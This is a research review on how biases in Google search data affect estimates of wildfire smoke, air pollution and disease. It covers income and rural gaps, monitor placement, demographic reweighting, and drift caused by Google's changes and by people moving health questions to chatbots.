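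To separate smoke from other pollution, the researchers took a monitor's reading of fine particles on days when satellites showed a plume overhead and subtracted the normal smoke-free level for that place and month. They then compared each area with itself at the same time of year, allowing for anything that affected the whole country on the same date. This matters because smoky areas may differ from others in many ways, while the wind largely determines which days are smoky.

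Searches for "air quality" rose even at low levels of smoke, and by similar amounts in richer and poorer places. Searches for "air filter" also rose on average, but the response to a day with 50 micrograms of smoke particles was 6.3 index points larger for each additional $10,000 of median household income. In roughly the poorest third of counties, the response was not distinguishable from zero. Searches about protection in general followed the same pattern. Smoke exposure itself was largely unrelated to income.

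A health department that estimated smoke from searches for "air filter" would therefore make large errors. If equal smoke covered two counties with median incomes of $40,000 and $90,000, the search response would be about 31 points larger in the richer county, on a scale of 100. Calibrating each county separately could scale up a weak response, but it can't help where searches don't respond at all. Searches for "air quality" would be a much better choice, because people can look up air quality for free, whereas people who search for a filter are often thinking of buying one.

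Burke and colleagues argue that lower internet use in poorer places does not explain the difference, because searches for "air quality" rose there too. This supports the view that behaviour bias depends on the query as well as the group. Two features of the data weaken the evidence for equal awareness.

The estimate for "air quality" is uncertain. The response fell by 0.5 points for each additional $10,000 of income, with a p-value of 0.85. A rough calculation from these figures gives a 95% interval of about −6 to +5 points. The data are therefore compatible with no income gap or with one nearly as steep as the gap for filters.

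The index also doesn't show differences in search volume between places, because the researchers scaled it separately for each one. Suppose smoke raises "air quality" searches from 10 to 100 per million in a rich area and from 2 to 20 per million in a poor one. If those are the lowest and highest weeks, the index will peak at 100 in both areas after a tenfold rise, although people in the rich area search five times as much. This difference would not affect a model fitted to each area separately, but a single model based on actual search shares would estimate far less smoke in the poor area.

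*Policies aimed at protecting Americans from wildfire smoke in their homes*, a summary from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, says that searches for protection rose only in wealthy neighbourhoods. The search data can't show this directly because they cover whole media markets, which are large enough to contain both rich and poor neighbourhoods.

Spanish searches for "purificador de aire" (air purifier) rose with smoke, as searches for the English equivalent did, but searches for "filtro de aire" (air filter) did not. Searches also rose less with an additional smoky day in places with more past smoke. Burke and colleagues think people there may have adapted, for example by buying filters. A model that estimates smoke from searches without accounting for past smoke would then underestimate current smoke in the places that have had the most.

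Underestimating smoke in poor areas could be dangerous even if those areas are no smokier than others. *Effect modification of the association between fine particulate air pollution* found that during the 2008 wildfires in northern California, smoke particles raised the risk of emergency visits for chronic lung disease most in the ZIP codes with the lowest socioeconomic status. For asthma, the study found increased risks at every socioeconomic level.

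### Conflicting evidence from California

A later study, *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Human Response to Wildfire Events and PM2.5 Exposure* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found less searching for both "air pollution" and "air purifier" in disadvantaged places. It compared smoke with searches in 11 Californian media markets over the same five years, using "air pollution" as a measure of awareness and "air purifier" as a measure of preparedness. The model allowed searches to respond to smoke over several weeks. An increase of 6.6 micrograms in smoke particles was associated with a 149% rise in searches for "air pollution", with an interval from 107% to 486%. Searches for "air purifier" were 34% higher in the first week and 68% higher in the second.

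Communities with greater socioeconomic vulnerability showed less interest in both terms. This conflicts with the nationwide result for "air quality", though the two studies may not be measuring the same thing. "Air pollution" is a more general phrase that students and people following the news may also use, while people who search for "air quality" often want today's reading. Calibration can also correct for a low level of interest more easily than for a weak response to smoke. Eleven markets are few for a comparison by vulnerability, since the poorer ones may also differ in climate, language and distance from fires. The study gives reason to doubt that awareness searches are free of income bias, but it is too small to settle the question.

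Sun and colleagues also found that searches responded more strongly to smoke in hot weather and less strongly when it was windy or humid. The same amount of smoke could therefore cause a larger rise in searches in a hot inland valley than on a cool, damp coast. A model could correct for this by including the weather, if it had enough data from both places.

News coverage can further widen the gap between search interest and smoke exposure. *Searching flames*, which examined searches about wildfires from 2004 to 2020, found short spikes during fire seasons and disasters, and the fires that drew the most interest worldwide were in Western countries, especially the United States. The Scientist's *Blazing a Trail Against Wildfires* reports that in California, searches for "wildfire smoke", "air quality" and "N95 mask" rose slightly during the Mendocino Complex fire but reached record levels after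 the Camp fire. The Camp fire's smoke may have been denser, or people may have learned from the earlier fire what to search for. In the latter case, a model fitted to one fire could badly overestimate the smoke from the next.

### Searches where there are no monitors

The best argument for using search data is that imperfect information may be better than none. Most US counties have no regulatory monitor for fine particles, but people there still use Google. If their searches can give even a rough warning of pollution, the data might be worth using despite its bias.

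The strength of this argument depends on who lives far from a monitor. In *Equity in the Distribution of Regulatory PM2.5 Monitors*, Haskell-Craig, Josey and colleagues (2025) measured the distance from 82,329 census tracts to the nearest of 969 monitors. The average was 19 km for urban tracts and 52 km for rural ones. Only 612 of 3,107 counties had a monitor.

Among urban tracts with similar pollution and population density, poorer ones were closer to a monitor, but among rural tracts, poorer ones were farther away. The typical rural difference was modest. In an otherwise average rural tract, the expected distance was 39 km if 4% of residents were poor and 44 km if 24% were. The distance can be much greater, as in some tracts in Seminole County, Georgia, where over 30% of people are poor and the nearest monitor is 150 km away, even though satellite-based estimates of their pollution are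 above the rural average.

The evidence on race is mixed. Haskell-Craig and colleagues found no systematic disparity across the country. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Regulatory Air Quality Monitor Locations* (Kelly, Cova and colleagues, 2024) found fewer monitors in neighbourhoods with larger shares of most minority groups, after allowing for population. The differences were small for each increase in share that the study measured. For example, neighbourhoods where 2.7% of residents were American Indian or Alaska Native had 4% fewer particle monitors than those where 1% were.

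The studies define access differently. Kelly and colleagues counted how many monitors covered a neighbourhood, using each monitor's official range, while the 2025 study used distance and also accounted for pollution levels. The 2025 study left out Alaska and Hawaii, where some of the groups with the largest gaps in Kelly and colleagues' study make up much of the population. *Making the Environmental Justice Grade* (2011) found that the areas least likely to have monitors were rural, with older and mostly white populations, and that Black and Hispanic Americans were more likely to have monitoring data for their area.

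Air monitors and search data therefore miss only some of the same people. Poor people in cities may be underrepresented in search data, but they tend to live near a monitor. Poor and older people in rural areas are more likely to be missed by both, so search data are weakest where the lack of monitors would make them most useful. These rural residents look up health questions less often than others, and a thinly populated county produces few searches of any kind. Google Trends may show the county's rare search terms as 0 or offer only a figure for a media market dominated by a distant city.

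The models are also hard to transfer to such places. Lin and colleagues found that searches for "cough" tended to fall when ozone rose in Los Angeles (a correlation of −0.40), but in Miami the correlation was weakly positive (0.13). A model fitted to Los Angeles would therefore predict cleaner air in Miami when searches for "cough" increased. The researchers advise adjusting the model to each city, but this requires pollution readings from that city. All ten of their test areas had monitors, so their results do not show how well searches work in places without them.

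Search data should also be compared with other information available to people without a monitor. In the ten cities, weather data worked nearly as well alone as with search data. Satellites cover rural areas, but Kelly and colleagues point out that satellites work poorly at night and through cloud or smoke, and do not measure air at ground level. Cheap home sensors could help, but Burke and colleagues found that neighbourhoods with them tend to be richer. To be useful in rural areas, search data would need to improve on estimates from weather and satellite data. Researchers could test this by hiding the readings from some rural monitors and predicting them with and without search data.

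Search data leave much larger gaps outside rich, English-speaking countries. In *Global information-seeking behavior of air pollution and cardiovascular disease*, Akhter, Ali and colleagues (2026) examined worldwide Google searches for five terms about pollution and five about heart disease from June 2020 to June 2025. Only 27 of the roughly 250 countries and territories on Google's list (a total inferred from the paper's percentages) had enough searches on both topics to meet their conditions.

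The researchers used only English search terms because Google Trends cannot put queries in several languages on a common scale. English is an official or main language in six of the seven countries they highlight for high combined scores, including Kenya, Ireland and the Philippines, so the map may reflect language as much as concern over pollution. They treated missing values as a sign of low interest, but acknowledge that using English probably under-represents the regions where pollution does the most harm. They note that poor internet access also leaves out some of the people most vulnerable to heart disease from pollution.

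The study compared searches with other searches, not with air quality, so even a strong correlation would not show that searches track pollution. The pandemic also distorted the results. The correlation between searches for "PM2.5" and "cardiovascular disease" was −0.14, but rose to +0.32 when Akhter and colleagues controlled for searches for "mask".

### When the difference in searching is the useful part

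Some of the factors that make searches a biased measure of smoke also make them useful for studying how people protect themselves, which outdoor monitors cannot measure. Burke and colleagues found that during the 2020 fires, average indoor levels of fine particles differed by a factor of more than 20 among San Francisco Bay Area homes with similar outdoor air. Habits such as opening windows seemed to matter more than income or the quality of the house, at least among people who owned sensors.

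SIEPR reports that Ashland, Oregon, planned to give air purifiers to vulnerable residents. If a city sent purifiers to the places where people search for them most, they would tend to go to richer areas. The city would be more likely to reach people who were breathing smoke without buying a filter if it used monitors to find the smoke and then looked for places where searches for protection had not risen. It would still need to ask residents whether they already had a purifier, because people who bought one during an earlier fire have no reason to search again.

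## Does a correction last when people change how they look for information?

People may search less for something, as with air purifiers, even when the smoke or illness is the same. Changes like this are a problem for both ways of correcting search data. Calibration assumes that searches still relate to illness or pollution as they did in the past, and reweighting requires knowing who is searching now.

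### How quickly the mix of searchers can change

Some of the clearest measurements come from politics. In *Online and Social Media Data As an Imperfect Continuous Panel Survey* (2016), Diaz, Gamon and colleagues at Microsoft studied searches for "Obama" or "Romney" before the 2012 US election. The searches came from a panel of 267,518 people who knew the research company Comscore was recording them and had given their age, sex and income when they joined. The researchers also collected every English-language tweet that named either candidate.

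People aged 18 to 24 made 28% of the searches but were 9% of voters, while people aged 65 and over made 6% and were 22% of voters. Fixed weights could correct for these gaps if the mix of searchers stayed the same, but it changed from day to day. Men made 55% of the searches on an average day and 33% on the last day of the Democratic convention. Searches did not shift this way with the televised debates, but men's share of tweets fell by 8, 5 and 3 percentage points on the three debate days. More than half of the election tweets on the day of the first debate came from people who had not tweeted about the election earlier in the study.

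Weights based on the average day would have made the convention figures worse. Men were 46% of voters, so an analyst would multiply men's searches by 0.46/0.55 = 0.84 and women's by 0.54/0.45 = 1.2. On the last day of the convention, these weights would have lowered men's share from 33% to 26%, further from 46%.

Diaz and colleagues therefore propose recalculating the weights continuously to match a fixed population, such as voters. They point out that the mix of people searching changes most during major events, when fast data would be most useful. They did not test whether continuous reweighting improves estimates, and they warn that errors in guessing users' demographics would carry over into the weights.

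If flu spreads mainly among women, their share of flu searches will rise, and weights that force that share back to its usual level would hide part of the outbreak. The weights should instead be based on each group's share of all searches, which changes only when the search engine's users change. But these weights can't show whether women are searching for flu more because they are ill or because they have seen news about it.

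The same people may also start making the same search for a different reason. Velichko and Mahmoud review studies in which searches for loss of smell rose one to three weeks before reported COVID-19 cases in some countries and periods. In other studies, the searches coincided with cases or followed them, especially after news coverage had made the symptom widely known. Demographic weights would not correct for this, since the mix of searchers may not have changed.

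### Changes in the data Google releases

Changes at Google can also shift a search series, and may have done so during Google Flu Trends. Cruvinel, Jorge and Lotto (2026), in *Digital data analysis in infodemiological studies*, note that Google periodically updates its sampling and does not disclose how it samples searches, scales them or groups them into topics. For example, if Google added a popular new cold remedy to its "influenza" topic, the index would rise even if flu cases did not.

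Outsiders cannot check the index against the original searches because neither Google nor Bing publicly releases its raw search logs (Bhuiya, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *The Times They Are A-Changin'*). The data Google does publish may not stay available for long. Its Trending Now page, which lists searches rising far above their predicted level, goes back only seven days.

*GoogleTrendArchive* (Urman, Hannák and Baumann, 2026) preserves this record through daily downloads of the page for 125 countries and many of their regions. It contains 7.6 million episodes in which a search was trending between November 2024 and January 2026, although about 14 days are missing because of server failures. Researchers can use it to find surges in searches they had not thought to look for, including new names for an illness.

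The archive is less useful for measuring how large a surge was. Google gives volumes in broad ranges such as "50K+" and "100K+", so a rise from 51,000 to 99,000 searches would leave the recorded figure unchanged, while a rise from 99,000 to 101,000 would double it. Google also combines related searches in ways it does not explain, and the archive has no information on who was searching. Nineteen small regions never had enough searches for any trend to appear.

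Urman and colleagues also warn of feedback loops. People may search for something because Google lists it as trending, and websites that compete for visitors may then produce more pages about it, which could prompt more searches. It would be easy to inflate a search signal this way, deliberately or not, but the archive does not show how often this happens.

### Health questions put to chatbots

People now take some of their health questions to AI assistants. In a 2024 KFF poll cited in *Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers to LLM-generated clinical questions*, 17% of American adults said they used chatbots for health information at least monthly. OpenAI has since reported that more than 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT for health and wellness advice each week, according to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026).

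In the surveys described earlier, uninsured people and Black adults were especially likely to ask chatbots about health. But someone who uses a chatbot may still search as often as before. To find out who has switched from search engines to chatbots, researchers need to follow the same people over time.

Shi, Gu and Zhu (*AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, 2026) measured how web searches of all kinds changed after households started using ChatGPT. They used Comscore's records of desktop browsing in 45,386 American households from October 2024 to July 2025, and compared households that started using ChatGPT with others that started later. Searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly after a household adopted ChatGPT, but 20 to 30 weeks after adoption they had fallen by about 39% of their earlier level.

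Households chose when to start, so other changes in their lives may explain part of the fall. The researchers therefore made a second comparison using a date set by OpenAI, 5 February 2025, when it opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts. Households that had already been using ChatGPT without an account did not detectably change how much they searched overall, but those that had previously searched least cut their searches by 36%.

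If the same holds for health questions, the people who already appear least in search data will appear even less. This is uncertain, because a household may search little for many reasons besides age or poverty, and people may treat health questions differently from other searches. *Predicting the Intention to Use Generative Artificial Intelligence for Health Information* notes that trust in generative AI is still limited, especially for complex health questions.

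ChatGPT probably had only a small effect on total search counts during the study. It reached at most about 8% of desktop households in any month, and Google about 49%. Even if every ChatGPT household also used Google and cut its searches by 39%, Google would have lost only about 6% of its desktop searches, assuming those households had searched as much as other Google households. The effect is likely to be larger now. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's.

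Some kinds of query may disappear from search data faster than others. Yom-Tov studied long queries in which people announce an illness. These resemble what people type to a chatbot, so researchers who use them to select patients could lose those patients early. Bhuiya and colleagues found that only 1.8% of the questions in Google's annual lists of popular searches were about mental health, a smaller share than in studies of chatbot conversations. This is weak evidence that people have moved such questions to chatbots, because the lists go back to 2011 and favour topics that suddenly became popular.

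Google and Bing also now show AI-written answers on their results pages. A person who reads one has still made a search, but may not click on a website or search again. This could affect the method Chang and colleagues used for vaccination, which relied heavily on clicks.

### How old weights could mislead

There appears to be no published study of how the move to chatbots has affected search-based estimates of illness, but a hypothetical example shows what could happen. In a town where half the people are younger and half are older, younger people make 600,000 searches a week and older people make 400,000. For every 1% of a group who have flu, 0.1% of the group's searches are about flu. An analyst weights each group's searches by its share of the population divided by its share of searches, which is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 for younger people and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 for older people. The estimates are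 then right whichever group is ill.

Younger people then start asking a chatbot half of their flu questions and some of their other questions. They now make 400,000 searches a week, the same number as older people. For the same amount of illness, they make half as many flu searches as before.

| Younger people ill | Older people ill | True rate | Estimate before the move | After the move, old weights | After the move, new weights |
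|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 4% | 4.0% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| 8% | 0% | 4% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| 0% | 8% | 4% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 4.0% |

With the old weights, an outbreak among older people looks twice as large as an equally large one among younger people. New weights, equal to 1 for both groups, fix the estimate for older people but only partly fix the one for younger people, who also search less when they are ill. When both groups are equally ill, the new weights make the estimate slightly worse, because the old ones gave extra weight to older people, who were still searching as before.

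Before any refit, someone who saw only the total probably wouldn't notice a problem, because a fall from 4.0% to 3.6% looks like a slightly milder season. Refitting the model to official figures as well would bring the first row back to 4.0%, but the other two estimates would be 3.4% and 4.6%.

### Search data inside general-purpose models

Some health researchers now use search data without choosing any queries. Google's Population Dynamics Foundation Model (PDFM), the system from the study of depression after childbirth described earlier, produces a list of numbers for each place, called an embedding. Researchers can feed these embeddings into an ordinary statistical model of almost anything, from diabetes to house prices.

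*General Geospatial Inference with a Population Dynamics Foundation Model* (Agarwal, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google built the first version. Google took the most common searches in each US postal code in July 2022 and kept the 1,000 that appeared in the most postal codes. It had no search data for places with fewer than 1,000 people. A neural network then combined the searches with the system's other data and could fill gaps with information from neighbouring or similar places. A small town without search data may therefore get a profile that partly describes the towns around it.

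The embeddings accounted for an average of 73% of the variation between postal codes in 21 health measures, and the search data alone accounted for 65%. However, the health figures were the CDC's modelled estimates, so, as in the asthma study described earlier, the model may partly be picking up differences between poor and rich areas. The search data alone also accounted for 66% of the variation in income.

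In the depression study by Muslim and colleagues, the embeddings closed none of the 21 gaps in accuracy between demographic groups. When the researchers set the screening threshold to find 80% of cases overall, the model found fewer than half of the cases among Asian mothers, with or without the embeddings. When they instead flagged the 20% of mothers with the highest predicted risk, the model found about 5,640 more rural cases a year with the embeddings than without them, but also raised about 23,500 more false alarms.

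Others have compared places rather than demographic groups. In *Geospatial foundation-model embeddings improve population estimation unevenly across space and scale*, Zhang, Cleary and colleagues (2026) used the embeddings to estimate the population of different parts of Brazil, Nigeria and the United States. The embeddings generally did better than maps and satellite data, but the gains were smaller in Nigeria, and in the United States the result reversed when they combined postal codes into counties. They caution that data on online behaviour are unlikely to represent all groups equally well.

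The evidence on change over time is mixed. Muslim and colleagues forecast dengue in Mexico one month ahead and got almost the same improvement from embeddings based on October 2023 data as from those based on October 2025 data. This suggests that the embeddings mostly describe lasting features of a place, which would make them less sensitive to people moving from search engines to chatbots but also less able to detect a new outbreak. The small improvement in predicting depression, however, disappeared when the researchers fitted the model to births up to 2019 and tested it on births in 2020 and 2021.

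Bell, Aides and colleagues (2025) report in *Earth AI* that Google has extended the embeddings to 17 countries and produced monthly versions covering two years. These could track changes in behaviour, but Google limits how long it keeps historical data, so Muslim and colleagues had to rely mainly on a single month. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where about 20% of people are online, they had to pool six months of searches to get enough data, which would blur any sudden change.

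Drift is also harder to trace in an embedding than in a list of queries. An analyst who sees that searches for "flu symptoms" no longer follow illness can drop that query. The individual numbers in an embedding can't be interpreted this way, and users can tell only which type of data each number came from.

### How to detect the drift

Analysts can narrow down the cause of a change by comparing downloads made at different times and data from different search engines. If Google has changed its sampling or scaling, a new download may give different values for past weeks than one saved earlier. Sampling alone can also cause differences. Cruvinel and colleagues recommend repeating downloads on different dates and measuring how well they agree, which would show how large those differences usually are. A change to Google's search page should affect Google but not Bing, usually from a particular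 date. A move to chatbots should reduce searches on both, more gradually and by different amounts in different groups.

Comparing searches with clinic visits would show whether searches had fallen relative to illness, but the share of sick people who visit a clinic can also change. If people start asking a chatbot whether they need a doctor, searches and visits could fall together, and the model would still appear accurate. The household survey of symptoms proposed earlier would reveal the error.

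Researchers who link people's searches to their symptoms could also track changes in where people look for information by asking them each winter. A sample of people who have recently searched for flu leaves out those who have stopped doing so, so researchers should choose participants at random and then follow them, as Diaz and colleagues recommend. They should also add new participants each year, because a panel recruited in 2024 would miss people who first went online later. Browsing records alone would not be enough, since Shi and colleagues could see that a household had used ChatGPT but not what its members had asked.

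Researchers also need to repeat accuracy checks for each group. Portela and colleagues tested their asthma models on a single year ending in June 2016, before ChatGPT existed. Repeating the test every year would show whether errors for one group had become consistently too high or too low. In the example above, this would reveal the problem much sooner than checking the total. Where a search company publishes its users' ages, researchers can do a simpler check by comparing them with patients' ages, as *Temporal Association Between ChatGPT-Generated Diarrhea Synonyms in Internet Search Queries* did for users of the South Korean search engine Naver and emergency patients.
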